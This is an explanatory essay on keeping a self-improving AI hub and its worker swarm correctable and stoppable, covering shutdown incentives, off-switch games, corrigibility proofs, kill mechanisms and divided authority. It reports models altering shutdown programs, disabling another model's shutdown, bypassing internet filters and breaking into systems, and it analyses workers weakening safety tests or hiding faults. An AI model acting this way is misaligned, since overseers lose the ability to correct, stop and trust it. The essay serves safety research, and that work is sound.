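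Testing a finished system on every possible input is rarely practical. An input of 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues suggest using a "judge" program to check each output as the system produces it. If an output fails the check, the system returns a harmless default instead.

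In the laboratory, the judge could compare the test suite before and after each patch and reject any patch that deletes a safety test. It could do this without understanding the hub or predicting which worker will try to delete one. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Even if it does, a filter can block a forbidden action that nobody predicted, provided every patch has to pass through it.

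The guarantee covers only what the judge checks. A worker could keep every safety test but shorten each one until it detects nothing. To prevent this, the judge would have to recognise a weakened test, which even people find hard. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, but they treat it as a separate problem and assume it is already solved.

Loops cause further trouble. An agent is typically a language model whose outputs lead to new inputs, over and over. Each output may finish and pass the judge, yet the loop may never end, and a series of acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also describe a reward that falls as time passes:

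*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

*R* is the reward for reaching state *s*, and *C* is a cost that rises until it exceeds any possible reward. A counter outside the agent's reach seems safer than the falling reward, which works only if the agent pursues that reward and stopping ends the cost. In a swarm, the counter would have to cover the whole group, because the loop continues if one worker stops but leaves its notes for a new one, much as the messages in July 2026 outlasted the agents that wrote them.

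If every agent is forced to halt, a program could in principle check whether each one is aligned, though the check might take too long and an agent might fail it. Self-improvement makes this harder because a patch can destroy a property that developers proved for the old version. A fixed filter outside the central AI avoids part of the problem, including the Löbian obstacle, because it checks the successor's outputs and doesn't have to trust the successor's reasoning.

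### Yampolskiy's four types of control

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that no design can give people both complete control and complete safety. He describes four types of control, which Uuk and colleagues borrow, and illustrates them with a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" to a self-driving car. Uuk and colleagues use the term "intention-based control" for what Yampolskiy calls "aligned control".

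| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from exercise |

His argument against explicit control rests on the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. The logic is sound, but the fault lies in the order, so a human assistant would have the same problem. The assistant can say that the order makes no sense and wait for another. If the hub gives its overseers this answer, they lose nothing they wanted and can still inspect, correct and stop it. The paradox therefore refutes only a definition of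 control that requires the AI to obey anything that can be phrased as an order.

Literal obedience has a more practical weakness, as the car on the highway shows. Yampolskiy also counts malicious orders as a safety failure, since an obedient system would carry them out. Such orders are a serious problem for society, but the problem concerns who the overseers are and who checks them. A laboratory can restrict who may give orders without giving up control.

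According to Yampolskiy, delegated control is unsafe, and it gives people no control by definition because the AI decides. His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that such a system would serve an imagined future humanity, whose values present people might reject. This is a good objection to that proposal, but he extends it to all ideal advisers by claiming that an adviser with the same values as people would not be very useful. That doesn't follow, because a doctor who wants the same outcome as a patient is still useful for their medical knowledge. Delegation can also be temporary. The laboratory could let the hub choose experiments for a week and then take the choice back, as long as the hub cannot prevent this.

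Yampolskiy describes the two types in between as trading safety against control without guaranteeing either. He offers no separate proof for them, and the failure of the two extremes does not show that every mixture fails badly. He accepts that people could give up some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. Such a system might well be good enough for the laboratory.

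### Whether the less intelligent can stay in charge

Yampolskiy claims more broadly that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. He supports this partly by quoting a remark that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

Intelligence is rarely the only advantage, though. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive who understands the business far better than they do, because the law gives them that power. The comparison has limits, since a chief executive has only human intelligence, but overseers can also do things that shareholders cannot, such as copying the hub, testing it in isolation and choosing what it learns from. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who think control may be nearly impossible if the gap in intelligence is large and the system is trying to escape, but add that people have one key advantage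 because they decide the system's goals. Weaker overseers often lost in the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, but that is a tendency in those games and doesn't prove that weaker overseers must always lose.

The word "permanently" makes the claim much easier to defend, because if every generation of AI carries the same risk, people will almost certainly lose control eventually. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk over infinitely many generations is at most 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ...). Permanent control is therefore mathematically possible, but each generation would have to be much safer than the one before it, even as the capability gap grew.

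Critics can also reply that nobody demands perfect control of other technologies. Aircraft and power stations fail, and engineers work to make failures rarer and less harmful. Yampolskiy supports his case with the engineering rule that anything that can fail will fail, but if that rule made AI uncontrollable, it would make aircraft uncontrollable too. He answers that the stakes are different, and that when a failure could destroy humanity, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He is right that a failure rate people accept in cars would be intolerable here. But a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is still far better than one in ten, even if neither is acceptable, so the size of the risk matters, and it can't be estimated from impossibility theorems.

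He also anticipates the objection that developers can choose which AI to build. He accepts it in theory but uses a rough calculation to argue that it will fail in practice. A leading machine-learning conference attracts more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there may attract 100. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, the chance that one of them builds the first general AI is about 9%. In the other 91% of cases, he says, people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI. Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build such a system, and even developers who neglect safety choose its training, tools and permissions. More importantly, he is now forecasting what laboratories will do rather than proving something about programs. The forecast could still be right, especially if competition rewards developers who skip the checks.

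Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Nobody has produced a counterexample for superintelligence, and Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it. According to *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a later book, he holds that people should not develop AI without proof that they can control it. This position doesn't depend on control being impossible, since someone who thinks control is likely but unproven could agree with it because of the stakes.

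### Ashby's law and a smaller task

One of Yampolskiy's more useful sources is the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose law puts the requirement of requisite variety into numbers. Suppose a system can produce *D* different disturbances and its regulator has *R* different responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below

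*D* ÷ *R*

If the workers can cause 600 kinds of problem and the overseers have 20 responses, at least 30 different outcomes remain possible. The overseers would need 600 responses to bring every problem to the same outcome. Yampolskiy concludes that an overseer for a superintelligence would need an almost unlimited range of responses, and that anything so creative would itself be uncontrollable.

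Overseers can often avoid this conclusion by making the task smaller. They don't need a single outcome, so the 30 that remain may be enough if all are harmless. They can also use responses that break the law's second assumption. Rejecting a patch has the same immediate result whatever is wrong with it, so one response deals with all 600 kinds of faulty patch. Overseers can also remove disturbances in advance. If the workers have no internet access, the overseers don't need a response to anything the workers might do online.

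A barrier reduces what overseers must regulate only if it holds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got internet access they were not supposed to have, and a more capable system may find gaps that a barrier's designers missed. Still, checking a barrier is a narrower job than predicting everything the systems behind it will do.

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that the simplest regulator that achieves the best possible control must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people would have to model a superintelligence to control it, which they can't do. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and overseers may need only an adequate one. To stop workers from editing the safety tests, for example, overseers need an accurate model of who can edit them, but not of how the workers think.

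Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd showed a related limit on how much information can help a controller. Each bit the controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one additional bit, beyond the reduction it could achieve without information. This limits how much five busy overseers can gain from reading reports, but not what they can achieve without reading anything, for example by locking the safety tests before the work begins.

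Ashby described another limit on regulators that learn only from their own failures. A thermostat that senses only the room's temperature cannot keep it perfectly constant, because it reacts only after the temperature has changed. Similarly, overseers who learn about faults only from accidents cannot prevent every accident. They need earlier information, such as from audits or from faults they plant themselves.

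Making the task smaller has drawbacks. Alfonseca and colleagues note that completely isolating a superintelligence could mean giving up its benefits. Milder restrictions would still slow some improvements. For example, the laboratory could let workers change the data loader freely but require a person's approval for any change to the safety tests. The data loader would then improve as fast as the workers can write code, while the safety tests would improve only as fast as five people can review the changes.

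## Correcting and stopping the hub and the swarm

Locked tests and blocked connections limit what the workers can do, but some faults will get past them, and the overseers will then have to correct or stop the system. Ordinary software doesn't resist this, but a hub that plans ahead might, because its plans may be more likely to succeed if nobody can interrupt them.

### Resistance without a wish to survive

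Suppose the hub chooses whichever plan it expects to cut training costs the most. If the overseers switch it off, costs stay where they are, so a plan that disables the switch can score higher than the same plan without that step. Any goal that the hub can't reach while it is off creates this incentive, even if the hub has no fear of death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Like the Gödel machine, the hub also has a reason to resist being given a different goal.

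Russell's argument that an AI would resist shutdown does not depend on anyone programming it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) mentions the opposing view that an AI would resist only with such programming. Russell's argument does assume a system that compares plans by their expected results, and it is unclear how well that describes today's language models.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what it would take to build an agent without this incentive. They wanted it to do more than tolerate correction. It should also avoid deceiving its programmers, and repair or report a broken stop button. For shutdown alone, they set out five requirements:

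1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get people to press it.
4. It builds only helpers and successors that also obey shutdown.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

### What to pay a hub for shutting down

The second and third requirements are in tension. Suppose the hub expects 10 points for finishing its work, and its designers give it 4 points for shutting down on request. If it reports a fault honestly, there is a 50% chance that the overseers will ask it to shut down, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points. Hiding the fault would reduce that chance to 10%, but the hub would lose 1 point if the work continued. It would then expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 points, so it has an incentive to hide the fault.

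The designers could raise the reward for shutdown to 16 points. Honesty would then earn the hub 13 points on average, but the hub could do something alarming that raised the chance of shutdown to 90%. Even if this reduced the reward for its work to 9 points, the hub would average 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 16 = 15.3 points. Honesty is the best choice only if the reward for shutdown is close to 10 points. The hub then gets about the same reward whether or not anyone presses the button, so manipulating the overseers wastes effort.

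An indifferent hub has no reason to maintain a button that does nothing until somebody presses it. It would lose nothing by installing a patch to the scheduling code that happened to disconnect the button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that provably meet all five requirements and a sixth. It also describes a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than people would want, so the requirements are incomplete.

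*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. If such a system escaped human control and reached its own off button, it would press the button, and the shutdown would also warn people about what the system could do. Soares and colleagues had objected that an AI like this might behave badly to make people switch it off, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious. A hub poses a further problem, because it could switch itself off and leave three thousand workers running.

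### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a way to make a machine value its off switch. In their game, a robot tries to benefit a person but isn't sure what the person wants. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the hub is considering a change to the laboratory's test software. It estimates a 60% chance that the change will benefit the overseers by 10 points and a 40% chance that it will harm them by 10 points. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, and switching off is worth 0. If the overseers always judge correctly, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, because they block the change whenever it would do harm. The hub therefore prefers to leave the decision to them.

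Real overseers make mistakes. If they judge correctly with probability *q*, whether the change is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10*q* − 0.4 × 10(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4

This is more than 2 only when *q* is above 0.6. Below that, a hub that wants to help the overseers does better by bypassing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Such a car should not give the toddler an off switch.

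The threshold rises with the hub's confidence. If the hub gives the change a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is at least one half, then acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1). Deferring is better only when *q* is greater than *p*.

| Hub's confidence that the change is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to overseers who are right 80% of the time | Value of deferring to perfect overseers |
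|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

A widening capability gap can move the laboratory down this table even if the overseers judge as well as ever. The hub could also be 95% sure and wrong, in which case it will bypass the overseers when they could have helped most. Designers could make the hub less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

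They also assumed that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The original game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. This assumption matters more than the others for a hub that reads everything in the laboratory, because a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

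### A helpful machine that shouldn't always ask

Even perfect judgement may not be enough if the overseers lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion program suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides want the highest score.

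| Operating system | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best strategy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 point. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 points. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

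In this model, an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which the assistant deferred less after the person received more information, or after the two could exchange a limited number of messages. An assistant that already knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. A hub that has read every document its overseers have read comes close to this, and it can't fit everything it knows into a two-page evening report.

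### Putting obedience above the task

Designers could instead make obedience worth more than any success at the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate goals, in order of priority: to wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task well.

Weights enforce the ranking. Suppose the agent's success at its task can change its total score by at most 20 points, and its side effects by at most 25. If a lie lowers the score by 60 points, no combination of the two can make lying worthwhile. The task reward must have an upper limit, since a large enough reward would otherwise outweigh any penalty.

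Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, such an agent waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth even when its overseers judge badly, which the off-switch game could not guarantee. But someone must approve every action, and the laboratory's overseers can examine only one patch in a hundred. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. To rule this out, he assumes that the overseers switch it off whenever they should expect it to do harm, given what they know.

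The proof for many rounds is much weaker than the one for a single decision. It requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain or lose in later rounds. With the weights Nayebi defines, this is possible only if the agent values each round less than a ninth as much as the one before. The upper limit on the chance of failure also rises quickly with the number of rounds. For an agent that values each round a tenth as much as the last, ten rounds multiply the effect of its errors by about 1.1 billion. Unless those errors are extraordinarily small, the limit reaches 100%, so the proof offers little reassurance about a hub that works for months.

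Soares and colleagues had already objected that a system with a reason to deceive people will look for deceptions that a penalty of this kind fails to define. They compare adding the penalty to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, when the sensible remedy is to redesign the toaster. Nayebi accepts that developers still have to measure truthfulness and the other goals accurately, but regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem. In the laboratory, it is the same problem as recognising a weakened safety test.

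Nayebi's agents pass all five goals on unchanged to any agent they create. In a self-improving swarm, workers also rewrite existing agents, so somebody has to enforce that rule from outside. The halting problem rules out a general test for altered agents, as it does for harmful programs. But Nayebi proves that checks over a limited number of steps are practical.

### Play, ask, trust, oversee

If a hub can't ask about everything, it has to learn when to ask. Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game models this choice, with the agent and the human choosing at the same time.

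| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays (acts alone) | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The human may replace the action or shut the agent down |

The guarantee holds only if the designers make each side's expected reward consist of a shared part and a private part that its own choices can't affect. If the agent gains by switching from asking to playing, the shared part must have risen, because the agent's private part hasn't changed. The human receives that shared part too, so the human cannot be worse off as long as being asked less often doesn't reduce the human's private part.

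Small departures from these conditions can add up. Suppose the human's and the agent's rewards can each differ from a common reward by up to 0.1 points per step, and both value each step 99% as much as the one before. Overman and Bayati's bound then allows the human to lose up to 40 points, or 400 times the per-step difference, when the agent gains by acting alone.

The first test of the game used a small grid world where the agent's usual route ran through lava. The human player knew which moves were dangerous but not which way to go, and corrected the agent with a random safe move. After training, the two avoided the lava completely and still reached the goal. In a second test, language models practised simulated jobs such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask for oversight at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. Another language model played the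 human, and the simulation made oversight succeed at every risky step where the agent asked. The test therefore measured how well the two models learned when to use oversight, but not whether real overseers would judge correctly.

### Interrupting agents that learn from one another

A worker can also learn from being stopped. If the overseers interrupt it whenever it edits the safety tests, and each interruption costs it reward, it may learn to make its edits when the overseers are unlikely to notice. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a *safely interruptible* agent as one that learns the same behaviour whether or not people interrupt it during training.

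El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues show in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that making each agent safely interruptible isn't enough. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and on a snowy day Adam is afraid to brake even though his brakes still work.

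Certain learning methods avoid this problem if each agent can see what every other agent does. Agents that see only their own actions can't tell whether a poor result came from their own choice or from somebody interrupting another agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues address this by telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted and leaving those steps out of training.

If the laboratory had to discard every step in which any worker was interrupted, it would lose most of the steps in a large swarm. If the overseers interrupt each of three thousand workers independently in one step out of a thousand, only 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, of the steps contain no interruption. The laboratory could keep more by dividing the workers into groups and discarding only the affected group's steps, but only if the groups didn't influence one another.

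The proofs also cover simple learners that keep a table of values, but El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work. They recommend their definition for systems that don't communicate. The laboratory's workers do communicate, so one could record in a shared file which edits lead to interruptions. Removing the interrupted step from training would not delete that record.

### What a stop order has to reach

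Suppose a worker has sent the laboratory's private code to an outside company, and the overseers order the hub to stop everything. The hub passes the order to its workers. Even if each worker is 99.9% likely to obey, about three of the three thousand will carry on. The order may also never reach other activities.

| What may keep running | Why an order through the hub may miss it | What the overseers can do directly |
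|---|---|---|
| Workers in the middle of a task | They may read messages only between tasks | Freeze the computers they run on |
| Copies on other machines | The hub may not know about them | Search the machines and withdraw access keys |
| A successor in training | It is not yet on the hub's list of workers | Halt the training job |
| Tasks set to start later | No worker is handling them when the order arrives | Block the scheduling software |
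| Work ordered from outside services | The provider doesn't take orders from the hub's workers to stop one another | Suspend the account and contact the provider |

The right-hand column describes stopping the swarm *beneath* the hub by taking away things it needs to act. These include credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems. The laboratory could issue keys that expire after fifteen minutes unless a machine controlled by the overseers renews them. If the overseers did nothing, the workers would then lose access whether or not they cooperated. This fails for keys the laboratory did not issue, such as those OpenAI's agents found on the internet in July 2026.

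Cutting the network stops workers from contacting other machines but lets them continue computing. Turning off the computers stops the computing too, but it can destroy evidence of what the workers were doing and leave changes half finished. The overseers would usually do best to cut the network, withdraw the keys and save the machines' memory before switching off the power.

One advantage of shutting down through the hub is that it may have information on which jobs are unsafe to interrupt. A worker that is moving a database, for example, could lose data if it stops halfway. Soares and colleagues point out that defining safe shutdown behaviour is a difficult problem in itself. The overseers could ask the hub for an orderly stop and give it ten minutes, after which the controls beneath it take effect whether or not it has finished. They need to make sure the workers' patches can't change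 those controls, and practise using the controls with the hub switched off.

### Going back to a safe state

Stopping the swarm leaves its faults in place, so to restart it safely, the overseers have to repair the current version or roll back to an earlier one. But an old backup may also be faulty. If a worker introduced a hidden fault on day 3, the overseers discovered it on day 20, and the laboratory keeps daily backups for fourteen days, then every backup they have contains the fault.

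Rollback needs a *known safe state*, a version that the overseers tested and then stored with its access rules and test suite. The laboratory needs to keep at least one such version for longer than it might take to notice a fault.

If the overseers have a reliable test for the new fault, they can find the last good version quickly. With 100 stored versions, they test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change from good to bad, and repeat. Seven tests are enough, provided the fault is present in every version after it first appeared.

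Restoring the version from just before the fault has another drawback, because that version may produce the fault again under the same rewards. Before they restart, the overseers have to change whatever made the bad patch attractive. They also have to replace any leaked keys.

### Do present models resist shutdown?

Some recent models have resisted shutdown in tests. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models simple math problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Some of OpenAI's models altered the shutdown program so they could continue, in some runs even after the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. In the 2026 tests of whether models protect one another, some models disabled the shutdown of another model.

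Researchers at Google DeepMind disputed the idea that the models Palisade tested were trying to survive. They argued that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had prioritized the first. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in their tests. In Palisade's later tests, clearer instructions often helped but did not stop every model from resisting.

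A model that finishes its task despite a stop order is still behaving as Russell's argument predicts, and it needs no wish to survive to do so. The remedy depends on the cause. If unclear instructions are to blame, developers can state which instruction takes priority and train models on examples. If the resistance continues after that, they have more reason to suspect that training has rewarded persistence too strongly. These tests used artificial settings where altering a file was easy, so they are poor evidence about whether a model could prevent its developer from turning off its computers.

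### The pauses of 2026

The events of summer 2026 are better evidence that developers can still do this. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training and testing of its most capable models, and in their use with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional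 safeguards in place.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests it had set up incorrectly. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In these cases, people decided which jobs their companies would run. The pauses did not test whether a model would accept a stop order, or whether its developer could recall copies held by others. The pauses also came after the harm. OpenAI had the ability to stop its agents during the July attack, but it didn't yet know that they were involved.

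By halting, the companies lost training time and delayed their research. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A laboratory whose swarm did nearly all its research would lose more from each day of a pause. It could reduce that loss by keeping some projects that people can continue without the swarm, and by regularly stopping the swarm for short periods to check that they can.

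## Dividing the hub's authority and checking it from outside

The more work a laboratory runs through one hub, the more it loses whenever it stops that hub. The overseers could reduce this dependence by giving the hub less to do. In the laboratory imagined here, the hub interprets instructions, assigns tasks, approves changes and reports results. Separate systems could do these jobs instead, and some designs have no hub.

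### Services instead of a manager

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a design without a central agent, called comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Some services develop new ones, so together they can eventually do every task people want done, at a level beyond human ability. No single system needs a goal as broad as running the laboratory.

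Under this design, overseers who wanted the next model to cost a fifth less to train would divide the work among separate services instead of giving a hub the whole goal. They would ask one service for ten ways to cut the cost, another to estimate the savings, and a third to list the safety tests each change would affect. The overseers would then choose an option and request the code for it. Each service would get only the data and computing time its task required. A service would have little to gain from disabling an off switch if its job ended within the hour.

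In Drexler's model, AI would still improve AI, but through many separate research tools rather than one system that rewrites itself. He expects strongly self-modifying agents to become easier to build but less useful. People could guide and monitor basic research without taking part in its fastest loop, and could more closely oversee the systems that act on the world. The laboratory would find it hard to separate the two, because its workers' research includes changing the safety tests.

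Drexler accepts that services would reduce the control problem without solving it, and that somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent. He also wants more research on how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent. Services could easily start to behave like one because delegating decisions to them is convenient. Overseers who have to choose among ten options every hour may ask another service to choose for them, and once that service has a memory and a standing goal, the laboratory has a hub again. Drexler argues that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. That may be true of yearly decisions, but organisations do have an incentive to hand over routine choices, because it saves them time every day.

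### Separating planning from approval

A laboratory that wants a hub can still limit the hub's powers. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) says an agent has a "logic monopoly" when it plans, carries out and evaluates its own actions. Ruan proposes a separation of powers like that in a state, where one branch sets the rules, another does the work, and a third checks the results before anyone releases them or takes an irreversible step. The laboratory could also split the checking into approval before a change and an audit after it.

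| Job | What the system does | What it must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Turns the overseers' instruction into tasks | Approve or install changes |
| Approval | Checks each change against the overseers' conditions | Propose changes or alter its own rules |
| Execution | Writes and runs code in a closed environment | Edit the safety tests or its own permissions |
| Audit | Compares the records with what the other systems reported | Earn rewards for finished tasks |

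With these limits, the hub could not gradually loosen its own approval rule, because neither the hub nor the workers could change it. The laboratory would have to enforce the limits through access permissions, since a model may fail to follow a written instruction. If the approval system reads only the planner's description of a patch, the planner still largely determines what gets approved, even though the two systems are separate.

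Ruan's paper offers little evidence that the full design works. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, its author belongs to a foundation whose blockchain and digital token the design uses, and its main example is a hypothetical international payment. But the principle of dividing authority is much older than the paper. Many companies enforce it without a blockchain by not letting the employee who orders a payment approve it.

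### Several hubs with a veto

The laboratory could also have several hubs check important changes. Suppose three hubs each accept 10% of bad patches and reject 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

| Who has to approve a patch | Bad patches accepted | Good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One hub | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

If the laboratory required all three hubs to agree on each of its four thousand patches a day, it would reject over a thousand good ones. It could instead apply this rule only to the forty or so patches that could do the most damage. Even if all forty were good, at least one hub would object to about eleven of them, and five people could examine those eleven.

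The benefit shrinks quickly if the hubs tend to miss the same problems, as monitors built on one model may. The laboratory would therefore do better to use hubs from different developers.

The hubs might also collude. Drexler considers collusion among highly capable systems fragile and easy to disrupt. The silence of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is a reason not to rely on this, but nearly all of them shared one model and a message board, and Drexler argues that such conditions matter. The laboratory would therefore want its hubs to have different models and rewards, and no private channel between them.

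### A guardrail without goals

A system that checks the hub would have less reason to collude if it had no goals of its own. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain what it has observed. Another answers questions with probabilities that account for uncertainty in those theories. Its developers would train the system to explain the world, not to act in it or to please people.

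As a guardrail, a predictor would estimate how likely each of the hub's proposed actions is to cause serious harm. An ordinary program would block any action whose estimated risk exceeded a set limit. The predictor would not be rewarded for finished tasks, so it would lack the hub's incentive to let a bad patch through. AI control research develops safeguards meant to work even if the model they restrain tries to get around them.

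Choosing the limit is hard. If the laboratory allowed every patch with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, four thousand patches a day just under the limit would cause harm about once every two and a half days. To keep the expected number of harmful patches below 0.01 a year, the limit would have to be about 7 in a billion, and nobody could confirm from experience that such small estimates were accurate.

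Most patches carry far less risk than the limit allows, so the laboratory could set a daily total for risk and let riskier patches use up more of it. It would also have to ask the predictor about combinations, because two patches that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Bengio and his colleagues described only a research plan, and the predictor would still need a definition of harm that covers a weakened safety test.

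### General ability from narrow workers

If the hub is removed, something else may take its place. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers what it calls the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. AGI here means AI that can do any task people routinely do. Agents that divide up a financial analysis, for example, may together produce a report that none could produce alone. With enough such combinations, the network as a whole could have general ability.

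This could happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better orchestrator. In the laboratory, one patch to the hub's scheduling code might match workers to tasks so well that the swarm gained new abilities overnight. Every worker would still pass its old safety tests because no worker had changed. Lattimer and colleagues found a small version of this effect in their mathematics experiment, where better organisation more than doubled one model's success rate. The overseers should therefore treat a change to the hub as a possible jump in ability and test the whole swarm again.

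There might be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve, how often new groupings produce new abilities, and whether some agents have formed a stable core that exchanges large amounts of information. They also think such a network could form without a central orchestrator, if agents can find one another and borrow or buy skills.

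### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence for networks of this kind. The most unusual is *market design*, in which agents trade services inside a closed environment with guarded connections to the outside, under rules that make harmful behaviour expensive. For example, an agent would pay a fee for each near-duplicate it adds to a shared database. An agent that takes on a dangerous task would leave a deposit and lose it if it misbehaves. The laboratory could charge its workers in computing time.

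The market would also have circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If agents suddenly began creating new tools or exchanging messages much faster than usual, the system would first slow them down and, if necessary, pause all non-essential activity. In an emergency, it could switch off the tools agents use to modify themselves. This might be the most valuable measure for the laboratory, since it would keep the overseers' checks from going out of date while the overseers investigated.

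The second layer, *agent safety*, sets minimum standards that each agent must meet before it joins. Overseers must be able to interrupt an agent and any work it has passed to others. The third, *monitoring*, combines automated systems with independent people with the power to intervene. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep some of the monitors' limits secret, because agents that know a limit may learn to stay just below it. The fourth, *regulation*, covers legal liability, insurance, international agreements and limits on how much power any group of agents can acquire.

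If each layer missed one harmful event in five and they failed independently, only 0.16% of such events would get past all four. But the layers may depend on shared parts, even in a market where no hub directs the work. For example, each agent would have an identity in a central register. If a worker could forge entries in it, the market might charge the wrong agent, the monitors might follow the wrong one, and the wrong owner might be held liable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people or the AI network itself could capture the central infrastructure and then disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

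They suggest that a network may still be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible exchanges between agents more easily than the hidden workings of one mind. The July 2026 incident gives this claim limited support. Investigators could read the agents' messages afterwards, but nobody at OpenAI was following them during the attack.

### What people have tried so far

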